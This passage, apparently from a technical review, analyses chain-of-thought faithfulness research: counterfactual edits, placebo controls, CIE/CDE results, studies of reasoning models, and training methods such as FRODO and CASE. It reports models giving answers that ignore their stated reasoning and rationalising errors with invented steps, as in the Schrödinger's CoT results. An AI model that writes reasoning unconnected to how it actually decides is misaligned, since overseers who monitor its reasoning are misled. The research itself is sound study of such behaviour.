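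Resampling meets the fourth requirement almost by definition, because the target model wrote the text. It is also a version of the matching idea in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, because the experimenter selects a suitable text from a collection instead of having one written to specification.

Whether the target model or GPT-4 writes the reasoning can matter a lot. On StrategyQA, it had large but opposite effects on the results for ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-70B. Paul and colleagues report little difference for LLaMA-3-70B, with 21.1 points using its own reasoning and 23.1 using GPT-4's. They also report that the 70-billion-parameter models could not write coherent reasoning without examples, so text from the target model is not necessarily better. These comparisons can't show how much the source alone matters, because the quality of the reasoning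 changes along with it.

Resampling can take many runs. If a model argues for "yes" in 1 run out of 50, the experimenter needs 50 runs on average to find one such argument. On easy questions, the model may never produce one.

The other drawback of resampling is that it yields usable counterfactuals only for questions on which the model was already undecided, and these answers are the easiest to change. A CIE from resampled reasoning therefore covers a different set of questions from a CIE computed on the whole dataset. To compare inserted with resampled text fairly, experimenters should test both on the same questions.

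The experimenter should select reasoning text by which answer it supports, as judged by an independent reader, and then have the target model answer again. If the experimenter instead keeps every run that ended in "yes", some of those runs may contain reasoning for "no" followed by a stray "yes", and the selection guarantees part of the result.

Resampled reasoning is more informative than inserted reasoning for monitoring a model in ordinary use, because it shows how the model responds to arguments it produces itself. Inserted reasoning can show whether text is able to override the model's answer on questions it otherwise always answers the same way. Llama's high CIE on the easy science questions shows that inserted text can do this.

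### Edits with a computable consequence

Rewriters are unnecessary if the reasoning is structured enough for a program to edit. *Breaking the Chain* gives the example of a short computer program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model writes down the intermediate value 4 and answers 8. The experimenters then change the 4 to a 7. The model should now answer 14 if it follows the written steps and 8 if it recomputes the result from the code, and any other answer is a mistake.

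The right response to an edit that changes one value can be calculated. The edit also leaves the wording, length and layout alone, so it meets requirements that are hard to meet in free text.

The main results cover eight models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen 3, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, on three datasets:

- **RiceChem:** the model grades a student's chemistry answer. It marks 6 to 8 checklist items true or false, and the grade follows from the marks.
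- **AVeriTeC:** the model checks a factual claim. It answers up to seven yes-or-no questions about the claim, and the verdict follows from the answers.
- **TabFact:** the model checks a statement against a table. It writes a query in a small formal language, and the verdict is the result of running the query.

The experimenters made a counterfactual edit to the model's structure if it was correct, such as flipping a checklist item, and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. They then started the model's reply with the edited structure, followed by the words "Final grade" or "Final Verdict". The model had to give its decision next, so it could not first write a correction of the kind that complicated GPT-4's math results.

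In the notation used here, C(x) is the decision that structure x implies, a is the model's original decision and b is its decision after the edit. The two scores are

F_ID = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = aᵢ]

F_Strong = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[C(xᵢ) = aᵢ and C(xᵢ′) = bᵢ]

F_ID is the share of items for which the decision matches the structure before any edit. F_Strong is the share for which it matches both before and after the edit. The table below shows averages over the eight models, and its last column is F_Strong divided by F_ID.

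| Dataset | Items | F_ID | F_Strong | Share of matches that survive the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 1,233 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 61% |
| AVeriTeC | 178 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 36% |
| TabFact | 1,252 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 57% |

The AVeriTeC result is the most striking. Qwen 3 8B's verdict agreed with its own checklist on 93% of claims, but it agreed both before and after the edit on only 29%. Checking only whether the original reasoning and verdict agreed would have made the model look highly faithful. Of the verdicts that agreed at first, 31% still agreed after the edit. Random guessing between the two possible verdicts would give 50%, so the model mostly kept its old verdict.

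The AVeriTeC prompt contains written explanations of the evidence, and the model is supposed to fill in the checklist from them. After a counterfactual edit, the checklist contradicts evidence that is still in the prompt. A model that follows the evidence is bypassing the checklist, but a careful person might do the same, so it is unclear whether this is unreasonable.

The experimenters tried to rule out reasonable doubt about the edit by telling the models that someone might have altered the structure and that it took priority over everything else. The strongest version of the instruction was to follow the structure even against common sense. The results were erratic. Qwen 3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on AVeriTeC, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.27 to 0.17 on RiceChem and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 on AVeriTeC. Doubt about the edit therefore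 seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the instruction should have removed it.

TabFact's low scores probably have a different cause. The verdict is either true or false, so even random verdicts should match about half of the queries. An average of 0.24 suggests that many queries were invalid and produced no verdict.

A model might also fail because it can't work out what the structure implies. One of the paper's RiceChem examples seems to show this. The instructions define the grade as the number of checklist items marked true, but the model marks four items true and gives a grade of 6. (The paper describes this checklist as supporting a 6.) When given the correct checklist, which has two items marked true, the model answers 2.

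To separate the two causes, the experimenters gave the models a tool that computes the decision, so a model only had to pass its structure to the tool. The gap between F_ID and F_Strong then fell below 0.03 in most cases, and it was 0.03 or less for every model on AVeriTeC. Two small models still had sizeable gaps on RiceChem, 0.26 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon 3 3B.

*Breaking the Chain* concludes that much of the gap came from difficulty with the calculation. The tool result doesn't settle this, because the tool would also stop a model from taking a shortcut from the claim to the verdict. A model that has to copy a checklist into a tool call no longer states its own verdict, so it can't base one on the claim. *Breaking the Chain* favors the shortcut explanation for CRUXEval, a set of short programs like the one above. There, the larger Qwen models ignored the edited steps most often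 without the tool, presumably because they could work out the answer from the code. A better test would show the model the edited checklist without the claim or evidence and ask for the verdict. If the model succeeds there but fails when the claim is visible, difficulty with the calculation doesn't explain the failure.

Most models followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, which the paper describes as models being easier to disrupt than to correct. But counterfactual edits apply to items where the model's structure was right, while corrections apply to the harder items, where it was wrong. A correction can also change several entries at once. These differences may explain some of the asymmetry.

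The experimenters also trained two of the models on pairs of responses, one that follows the edited structure and one that keeps the old decision. This raised Qwen 3 8B's F_Strong on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.73, a bigger gain than any instruction produced, but left it almost unchanged on AVeriTeC. The paper also reports that the training raised F_ID on AVeriTeC from 0.72 to 0.93. That gain is doubtful, since the main results already give 0.93 for the untrained model.

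The method gains precision but can't test free-form arguments like those about Poseidon or asteroids. A model may also treat a required checklist differently from reasoning it writes freely. The results are strong evidence that an answer can agree with the steps without depending on them, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary reasoning.

### Random flips and placebo rewrites

Even a perfect rewriter leaves one problem, which is that answers can change for no relevant reason. If a model gives answer k with probability pₖ, two independent draws differ with probability

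1 − Σₖ pₖ²

For the 0.9 to 0.1 split in the earlier example, this is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18.

The number of answer options matters mainly when the model is unsure. The table assumes that the options other than the favourite share the remaining probability equally.

| Probability of the favourite answer | 2 options | 4 options | 8 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 19% | 19% |
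| 0.7 | 42% | 48% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes random flips rarer than a temperature of 1 would, because it shifts probability towards the most likely token. They also use a top-p of 0.9, so the model samples only from the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9.

Suppose the answer is a single token and the model's raw probabilities for two answers are 0.9 and 0.1. The temperature changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 9^(1/0.7), or about 23 to 1, so the more likely answer has a probability of about 0.96. If temperature is applied first, as is usual, that answer passes the 0.9 cutoff by itself, the other drops out, and the model gives the same answer every time. With raw probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, both answers remain, at about 0.77 and 0.23, and two draws differ 35% of the time. Random flips in this evaluation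 should therefore come almost entirely from questions on which the model is fairly undecided. Datasets such as LogiQA presumably have many of these, and ARC-Easy has few.

*Breaking the Chain* avoids sampling noise by using a temperature of 0, at which the model always picks the most likely token. But a trivial change in wording can still flip the answer when two options are nearly equally likely.

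A placebo rewrite measures both kinds of irrelevant change. For the CIE, the rewriter restates the target model's reasoning so that it supports the same answer. For the CDE, it rewords the question without changing the correct answer. The experimenter then counts how many answers change, as in the real test. The placebo should come from the same rewriter and differ from the original about as much in length and style as the real counterfactual does. Replacing a few words with synonyms would change the text too little and make the baseline too low.

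The Paraphrasing test that Zaman and Srivastava examined makes a similar swap but uses the result as a faithfulness score, whereas here the result is a control. Running the original prompt a second time gives another control, which shows how much of the placebo rate comes from sampling.

Suppose the CIE is 0.60 and the placebo rate is 0.20. The simple difference is 0.40, but this understates the effect, because chance can also hide a real change by moving an answer back. Let F be the measured flip rate, f the placebo rate, k the number of options and s the share of items that the counterfactual really moves. If chance flips are equally likely on every item and land on each other option equally often,

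F = s · (1 − f/(k − 1)) + (1 − s) · f

and therefore

s = (F − f) / (1 − f · k/(k − 1))

With two options, s is 0.40/0.60, or 67%, and with four it is 0.40/0.73, or 55%. The same two measurements imply a larger effect on a yes-or-no task because a random flip there always undoes a real one.

In practice, random flips cluster on the items where the model is unsure, so the formula gives only a rough correction. Reporting the placebo rate next to the CIE and CDE is safer than reporting a corrected number alone. Because both tests use the same questions, the experimenter can also count the items that change only under the counterfactual and those that change only under the placebo. If the first count isn't clearly larger than the second, the score doesn't show that the new content had an effect.

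Wang and colleagues report no placebo rate, so low scores such as Llama's CDE of 0.104 on LogiQA are hard to interpret. With 500 questions, that score also has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points either way.

The CIE has a similar problem on yes-or-no questions. Each of the three untuned models has its lowest CIE on StrategyQA, between 0.61 and 0.73, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 on the multiple-choice sets. Guessing would change 50% of the answers with two options and 75% with four, so part of this difference could reflect the number of options. Guessing can't explain scores as high as 0.98, but copying the option named in the reasoning could. A placebo wouldn't reveal this copying if it named the original option just as plainly.

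## What the two effects have shown about models

Paul and colleagues made the first large measurement of both effects. They tested twelve language models on 500 StrategyQA items, 300 GSM8K items and 175 Causal Understanding items, and scored each effect as accuracy points lost. The models are now outdated (the newest, LLaMA-3-70B, came out in April 2024), but the results still show how much the two effects vary between models and tasks.

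The table gives a selection of the controlled results, for which GPT-4 wrote the reasoning.

| Model | StrategyQA CIE | StrategyQA CDE | GSM8K CIE | GSM8K CDE | Causal CIE | Causal CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, with worked examples | 24.9 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 | −2.3 | 8.6 |
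| LLaMA-3-70B | 26.6 | 30.6 | 57.2 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Stable-Vicuna-13B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| ChatGPT | 2.6 | 13.6 | 57.8 | 16.6 | 4.6 | 10.8 |
| Flan-Alpaca-11B | 31.2 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 3.4 | 9.2 |

The CIE is larger than the CDE in eleven of the twelve controlled results on GSM8K, but in only five on StrategyQA. A likely reason is that a model can often answer a StrategyQA question from facts it has learned, whereas a math word problem usually takes several calculations, which the supplied steps already contain.

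If a model always followed GPT-4's reasoning on GSM8K, its accuracy would start near GPT-4's 81.1% and fall to nearly zero when the reasoning changed. LLaMA-3-70B's accuracy fell by about 70% of that amount. On StrategyQA, where GPT-4's accuracy is 93.5%, it fell by less than a third of the corresponding amount.

Small differences in these results probably mean little. LLaMA-3-70B's CIE on StrategyQA is 26.6 in the main results but 23.1 in an appendix, both with GPT-4's reasoning, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The p-values are also hard to accept. One answer on Causal Understanding accounts for 0.6 points, so Stable-Vicuna's CIE of 0.6 is a net loss of one answer. Yet the paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for it and doesn't name the test.

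### GPT-4 and longer problems

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Paul and colleagues also measured natural effects, with each model writing its own reasoning.

| Model | StrategyQA indirect | StrategyQA direct | GSM8K indirect | GSM8K direct | Causal indirect | Causal direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 15.3 | 9.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 22.2 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

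GPT-4's direct effect is larger than ChatGPT's on every task. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4 starts with higher accuracy, so its accuracy can fall further, but a gap remains after accounting for this. On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 lost 37% of its accuracy when the question changed, while ChatGPT lost about 1%.

On Causal Understanding, a task with yes-or-no answers, GPT-4's direct effect was 48 points. Changing the question reduced how often it gave the original right answer from 72.5% to 24.5%. If every altered question reversed the right answer, as Paul and colleagues intended, GPT-4 answered the new questions correctly about 75% of the time, which is as good as its usual accuracy. Keeping the old reasoning therefore seems to have hardly lowered its accuracy. But GPT-4 wasn't ignoring all reasoning, because changing the reasoning alone lowered its score by 29.1 points.

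Paul and colleagues also split the GSM8K results by the number of reasoning steps.

| Steps | LLaMA-3-70B indirect effect | ChatGPT indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.9 | 65.6 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 53.9 |
| 4 | 43.2 | 61.2 |
| 5 | 41.8 | 55.0 |
| 6 | 37.5 | 21.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

The paper concludes that longer reasoning makes these models less faithful. This may be true, but the same pattern would appear if the models got fewer of the long problems right to begin with, because they would then have less accuracy to lose. The paper doesn't report the starting accuracy for each length. The last rows may also cover very few problems. ChatGPT's 25-point drop at seven steps, for example, could be a net loss of one correct answer on a set of only four problems.

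### Testing each link for significance

Bao and colleagues (2025) instead used a significance test to check whether each link into the answer exists at all, then combined the results into a causal structure for each model and task.

To test whether the reasoning affects the answer, they kept the prompt and replaced the model's reasoning with either golden reasoning (correct worked steps, available for four of the six tasks) or corrupted reasoning. They corrupted the reasoning in math tasks by replacing numbers with random digits, and in logic tasks by negating the last third of the statements.

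The researchers tested the link from the prompt to the answer by changing the text around the problem while keeping the problem and the reasoning the same. In one version, GPT-4 reworded the task description, for example by addressing the model as a chef or a detective instead of a math teacher. In the other, the researchers added a biasing statement, such as "I think the correct answer is" followed by a wrong answer.

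They used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that change between right and wrong. If L items go from right to wrong and G go from wrong to right, the statistic is

(L − G)² / (L + G)

A value above about 6.6 gives a p-value below 0.01, the threshold they chose.

The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy and how many points it gained or lost under each change. ProofWriter and FOLIO are sets of logical deduction problems.

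| Task | Accuracy (%) | Golden reasoning | Corrupted reasoning | Reworded prompt | Biasing statement | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.2 | +25.8 | −72.4 | 0.0 | +0.4 | Chain |
| FOLIO | 58.8 | – | −9.3 | −1.0 | −2.5 | Chain |
| Six-digit addition | 78.2 | −1.4 | −1.8 | −25.0 | −55.4 | Common cause |
| Three-digit multiplication | 45.4 | +18.4 | −45.4 | +3.4 | −4.2 | Full connection |
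| ProofWriter | 52.0 | +25.7 | −9.3 | −0.3 | −1.7 | Full connection |
| LogiQA | 48.0 | – | −4.0 | −0.7 | −4.7 | Full connection |

(Multiplication counts as a full connection because the biasing statement cost a significant 15.4 points when the model had golden reasoning.)

The two effects showed nearly opposite patterns on GSM8K and addition. On GSM8K, corrupted reasoning reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct answers from 371 out of 500 to 9, and golden reasoning raised them to 500. Changing the text around the problem had almost no effect. On addition, neither golden nor corrupted reasoning made much difference, but a wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by 55.4 points, even though the model's context often contained correct or mostly correct steps.

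The model's accuracy without written reasoning helps to explain the contrast. When Bao and colleagues asked for the answer directly, GPT-3.5-Turbo got 96.2% of the six-digit additions right but only 30.0% of the GSM8K problems. It didn't need written steps to add, and it did worse with them, even when they were perfect. On GSM8K it needed the steps, and its answers followed them.

Bao and colleagues tried several ways of corrupting the reasoning and kept the ones that worked. Negating statements at the beginning or in the middle had little effect, so they negated those at the end. Swapping names or reordering steps usually made the model start a new line of reasoning, so they dropped those methods. Their results therefore show that some changes to the reasoning affect the answer, but a typical change may have less effect.

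### Reading the two effects together

Neither effect alone is enough to identify the structure. A high CIE fits either a chain or a full connection, and a low CDE fits either a chain or isolation. Together, the two effects seem to identify one of the four structures, and the results of Paul and colleagues include an example of each structure.

| CIE | CDE | Matching structure | Example | CIE and CDE |
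|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Causal chain | LLaMA-3-70B on GSM8K | 57.2 and 5.2 |
| Low | High | Common cause | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on StrategyQA | 8.4 and 30.5 |
| High | High | Full connection | Flan-Alpaca-11B on StrategyQA | 31.2 and 47.9 |
| Low | Low | Isolation | Stable-Vicuna-13B on StrategyQA | 3.5 and 2.5 |

This matching is useful as a rough guide but fails in several ways.

A statistically significant effect can be small. Bao and colleagues classify both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as causal chains on GSM8K, but corrupted reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by only 1.6 points, compared with 72.4 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 counts as a chain because golden reasoning raised its accuracy significantly, from 94.8% to 100%. A measurement like the controlled indirect effect (CIE) would put the two models at opposite ends of the scale.

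A larger effect can also be non-significant when a smaller one is significant. The biasing statement lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by a net 10 of 600 ProofWriter items, or 1.7 points, which was significant. Corrupted reasoning lowered GPT-4's score by a net 10 of 204 FOLIO items, or 4.9 points, which was not. The test statistic depends on how many items changed in each direction as well as on the net change. It is 10 if ten items go from right to wrong and none go the other way, but only 5 if fifteen are lost and five gained.

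The structures are also unstable near the threshold. GPT-3.5-Turbo's structure on LogiQA is a full connection with no worked examples in the prompt, a chain with two, isolation with four and a chain again with eight. Corrupted reasoning lowered its score by 4.0, 4.3, 2.2 and 3.5 points in these runs. The structure probably changed because small effects fell on different sides of the threshold, not because the model worked in three different ways.

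Bao and colleagues change the prompt but leave the problem itself in place, whereas measuring the CDE involves replacing the problem. This difference matters most for models classified as isolated. They put GPT-4 on LogiQA in this category because neither corrupted reasoning nor any change to the prompt had a significant effect. But GPT-4 got 68.5% of these four-option questions right, so its answers must depend on something. As Bao and colleagues acknowledge, an isolated model may take its answer directly from the question. If so, replacing the question would reveal a high CDE, and the model's classification would change from isolation to common cause.

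**Average scores may not show whether individual answers depend on both the reasoning and the question.** Suppose a model follows only its reasoning on half of the items and only the question on the other half. Its CIE and CDE would both be 50%, which looks like a full connection, although no answer depends on both. Item-level results can distinguish such a mixture from a full connection, because in a mixture no answer changes in both tests. For Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, the scores from Wang and colleagues imply that at least 160 of 500 answers changed in both, so a mixture can't fully explain those scores.

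Bao and colleagues tested four models on six tasks and found 4 chains, 5 common causes, 10 full connections and 5 cases of isolation. Given these problems, the exact counts aren't very reliable. The finding that a single model varies across tasks is better supported, since GPT-3.5-Turbo's results on GSM8K and addition are far too different to come from noise.

### Examples in the prompt

Both studies report that worked examples strengthen the link from the reasoning to the answer and weaken the direct link from the question to the answer. Paul and colleagues found that examples raised LLaMA-2-7B's CIE on GSM8K from 27.5 to 45.6 and lowered its CDE from 8.5 to 0.9. On StrategyQA, examples left the CIE about the same but lowered the CDE from 25 to 10. On Causal Understanding, both effects rose.

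When Bao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo two, four or eight examples instead of none, the average effect of changing the reasoning rose from 0.208 to between 0.227 and 0.251, and the average effect of changing the prompt fell from 0.122 to between 0.049 and 0.065.

The fall in the prompt's average effect comes almost entirely from addition, where the effect dropped from 0.408 to 0.104 with two examples. Averaged over the other five tasks, it rose from 0.037 with no examples to 0.064 with eight. On FOLIO, the examples changed the causal structure from a chain, where the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning, to a full connection, where the prompt also affects the answer directly.

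Examples can greatly reduce a strong shortcut, as they did for LLaMA-2-7B on StrategyQA and GPT-3.5-Turbo on addition. The evidence that they help more generally is weak and comes from one model in each study.

### Training on preferences

Paul and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people prefer, may discourage faithful reasoning. They note that ChatGPT and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat have larger direct than indirect effects. But on GSM8K, ChatGPT's indirect effect (57.8) is larger than its direct effect (16.6). Stable-Vicuna, which they also list as an RLHF model, has a larger indirect than direct effect on all three tasks.

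The case therefore depends mostly on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, whose GSM8K result is strange. Its CDE of 36.7 means it was at least 36.7% accurate with GPT-4's original reasoning, and its CIE of only 1.4 means it was still at least 35.3% accurate with the altered reasoning. But in the tests by Bao and colleagues, the same model got only 27.0% of GSM8K problems right with its own reasoning and 6.0% without any. The altered reasoning would have to help the model, which is possible because steps with the wrong numbers can still show which operations to use, but this seems unlikely in a model this weak.

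Bao and colleagues also found that LLaMA-2-7B-Chat depends heavily on its reasoning on GSM8K. Golden reasoning raised its accuracy from 28.0% to 79.8%, and corrupted reasoning lowered it to 11.6%. The model's CIE and CDE may have been swapped in the paper's table. Reversing them would give a CIE of 36.7 and a CDE of 1.4, close to the other models' scores. Nothing in the paper confirms this, but I would not base a claim about RLHF on this model.

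Bao and colleagues make a cleaner comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and one then trained further by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The average effect of changing the reasoning fell from 0.204 to 0.179 with fine-tuning, then to 0.138 with DPO. The effect of changing the prompt rose from 0.111 to 0.156, then fell to 0.066. Bao and colleagues conclude that both kinds of training weaken the link from the reasoning to the answer.

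On math, lower accuracy explains much of the decline. The table shows the GSM8K results.

| Version of Mistral-7B | Accuracy (%) | Points lost with corrupted reasoning | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 43.4 | 42.6 | 98% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.4 | 47.0 | 97% |
| DPO | 32.4 | 31.2 | 96% |

All three versions lost nearly all their correct answers. The DPO version lost fewer points only because it started with fewer correct answers. Multiplication is similar, with accuracy falling from 17.6% in the base model to 1.0% after DPO.

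ProofWriter gives better evidence of a weaker link between reasoning and answer. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the base model's score by 16.3 points but did not lower the other versions' scores. This result covers only one model family on one task. DPO is also a different method from the RLHF behind ChatGPT, and the preferences used to train this version of Mistral came from GPT-4, not from people. Neither study establishes that human feedback in general makes reasoning less faithful.

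### Model size

Paul and colleagues report that going from 7 to 70 billion parameters increases the indirect effect. They support this in their main table by comparing LLaMA-2-7B with LLaMA-3-70B, which differ in generation as well as size. Within the LLaMA-2 generation, the indirect effect on StrategyQA does not increase with size. It is 24.5 for the 7B model and 24.1 for the 70B model. They also report that the indirect effect gets worse in more capable models on some tasks.

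The two studies agree most closely on GSM8K, where the more capable model in each pair lost fewer points from bad reasoning. In Paul and colleagues' natural tests, GPT-4 lost less than half as many points as ChatGPT. In Bao and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost 16.4 points and Llama-2-70B-Chat lost 3.2, while GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 72.4 and GPT-4 lost 1.6.

GPT-4 was 93.2% accurate with corrupted reasoning but only 49.6% accurate when it had to answer directly. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the figures were 52.0% and 16.6%. These stronger models must have used the intact parts of the reasoning or written new steps, as GPT-4 did in Paul and colleagues' tests, rather than taking their answers straight from the question.

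GPT-4 didn't recover from corrupted reasoning on every task. On three-digit multiplication, corrupting its reasoning cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 4.0%, although it could answer almost half of those problems directly. So greater size and capability don't move a model towards one structure, because how a stronger model handles bad reasoning depends on the task.

### Newer models and reasoning models

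A limited search found no CIE or CDE values for models released in 2026. The newest untuned models with both scores seem to be the three that Wang and colleagues tested, which came out in 2024 and 2025 and have at most 8 billion parameters. They fall somewhere between a chain and a full connection, but their scores are flip rates, which can't be compared with the accuracy losses above.

Other experiments on recent models change or inspect the reasoning without computing either score. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) examined when an answer first appears inside a model in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They gave nine models from 2024 small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?" and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict values from the models' hidden states.

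For problems like this one, the best probe could decode the final answer from the question's hidden states only 18% to 26% of the time, depending on the model. Once the model was writing its reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 93%. The intermediate value B was easier to decode before the reasoning, with accuracy of up to 67%, but it too could be decoded reliably only during the reasoning.

A probe can show that a model's hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Kudo and colleagues copied hidden states from a run on one problem into a run on another, keeping the written context fixed. Copying states from the reasoning often switched the final answer to the other problem's answer, whereas copying states from the question had little effect. These interventions closely resemble the CIE and the CDE but act on hidden states. The results suggest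 a causal chain, in which the question affects the answer mainly through the reasoning.

However, the problems made that result more likely. Kudo and colleagues designed them to require step-by-step work and gave the models three examples in the same format. The reasoning also copied out the equations it needed, so the models had little need to use the question again. The authors accept that simpler tasks may give different results.

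Reasoning models are also difficult to test because their thinking often includes mistakes, revisions and abandoned ideas. A model that reverses an altered step may therefore be working normally. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) addresses this by testing two kinds of faithfulness. Intra-draft faithfulness is whether the conclusion of the thinking depends on the steps before it, and deliberate correction of a step counts as faithful. Draft-to-answer faithfulness is whether the final answer depends on the thinking. The paper tests both by inserting counterfactual changes, and labels every step as either continuing the argument or backtracking.

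*RFEval* (2026) gives reasoning models flawed counterfactual reasoning. It counts a model as faithful if the model follows the flaw to a wrong answer or corrects it in writing, and as unfaithful if the model corrects it silently.

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, on sums of two three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model's reasoning adds 400, then 30, then 5. When the researchers changed a digit in one step, the next number changed to match 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps.

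In one of these steps, the model only had to copy the finished sum, and it copied the altered sum about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half of cases it had already determined its answer independently of the reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because the model could still have reached the original sum from the unaltered parts of the reasoning.

They then let the model continue writing after the change. People labelled 60 of the results, and a language model labelled all 3,072.

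| What the model did | People's labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the error openly | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Added steps that made the error look intentional, then reached the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Gave the right answer despite the error, without acknowledging the conflict | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In about 70% of cases, the model corrected the error in writing before it answered. The flip rate would miss these corrections, because the answer changes only when the model follows the error. That rate would be between 3% and 12%, which would make the reasoning seem to have almost no influence. Some of the corrections could be rationalisations, as Kang and colleagues point out, since a model that already knows the sum could also write "wait" and repair the step. The 22% to 23% of cases in the last two rows are clearer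 evidence that the model sometimes justifies an answer it has reached another way.

Their last experiment suggests that changing the reasoning also changes how the model uses it. They recorded the model's attention patterns, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token, in 20 ordinary runs on other sums. They then imposed these patterns on runs with an altered step. The model followed the altered step 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. As a control, they imposed patterns from other runs with an altered step, and the rate was 14.7%, so the increase comes from the ordinary patterns rather than from simply fixing the attention.

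This result is for one step of one simple task, and imposing attention patterns is an artificial intervention that may force the model to use a number it would normally check against the rest of the text. But if the result holds more widely, a low CIE can't show that a model doesn't use its reasoning in ordinary conditions, because the model may rely on a step when it is right and use other text when it is wrong.

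## Training models to raise one effect and lower the other

A causal chain requires a high CIE and a low CDE, which suggests training a model to change its answer when the reasoning changes and keep it when only the question changes. FRODO, from Paul and colleagues, appears to be the first method to use the indirect effect as a training signal. CASE, from Wang and colleagues, targets both the indirect and direct effects.

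### FRODO: rewarding the indirect effect

FRODO uses two small models. The inference module generates reasoning from the question, and the reasoning module generates an answer from the question and that reasoning. Paul and colleagues trained the inference module with DPO to prefer correct reasoning over counterfactual or irrelevant reasoning.

The reasoning module learns from a weighted sum of three losses. Here x is correct reasoning, y is the correct answer, and y′ is the answer that the counterfactual reasoning x′ leads to:

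Language-model loss = −log p(y | z, x)

Counterfactual loss = −log p(y′ | z, x′)

Margin loss = max(0, 1 − IE), where IE = h(z, x, y) − h(z, x′, y)

The counterfactual loss pairs the same question with a second answer, so the module can't reach a low loss by memorising an answer for each question. In the margin loss, h is the model's raw score for an answer, and IE is how far the correct answer's score falls when the reasoning changes. If the score is 4 after x and 1 after x′, IE is 3 and the loss is zero. If the score falls only from 4 to 3.5, IE is 0.5 and the loss is 0.5.

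The paper gives the margin loss as max(0, IE + 1), which would train the model to lower IE. This is probably a misprint, because the stated aim is to widen the gap and removing the loss lowered the CIE.

With T5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, FRODO had a CIE of 39.9 on StrategyQA, compared with 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning with reasoning. FRODO's CIE fell to 34.6 without the counterfactual loss and to 36.2 without the margin loss. On QuaRel, the dataset with the kitten and the carpet, the CIE was 31.2 with FRODO and 29.2 with ordinary fine-tuning.

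However, these scores are accuracy losses, and FRODO also made the model much more accurate, with 82.1% on StrategyQA compared with 65.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. If each model started the CIE test near its usual accuracy, both lost about 49% of that accuracy on StrategyQA, while on QuaRel FRODO lost 33% and ordinary fine-tuning lost 35%. FRODO's higher CIE may therefore largely mean that it had more right answers to lose, although the starting accuracy may have been different in the CIE test, where GPT-4 wrote the reasoning.

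FRODO also keeps the question in the answering module's input. Because one module answers from another module's text, a good score shows that the pipeline is consistent, as Wang and colleagues point out, but not that a single model uses its own reasoning.

### CASE: four datasets and a mask

CASE fine-tunes a single model on four datasets. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept its original reasoning only if it reached the correct answer.

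| Dataset | Question | Reasoning | Target answer | Tokens that count towards the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Correct | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Unchanged | Supports another answer | The other answer | Answer |
| Misleading cue | Adds a professor's wrong answer | Correct | Correct | Answer |
| Empty question | Removed, with any answer options kept | Correct | Correct | Answer |

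In the water-cycle item, the correct answer is A, deposition of sediments. The model learns to answer A after reasoning about erosion, even if a professor favours C or the question is missing. It also learns to answer B after an argument for mountains. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the losses on the four datasets. The loss on the counterfactual dataset excludes the reasoning tokens, because including them would teach the model to write false arguments.

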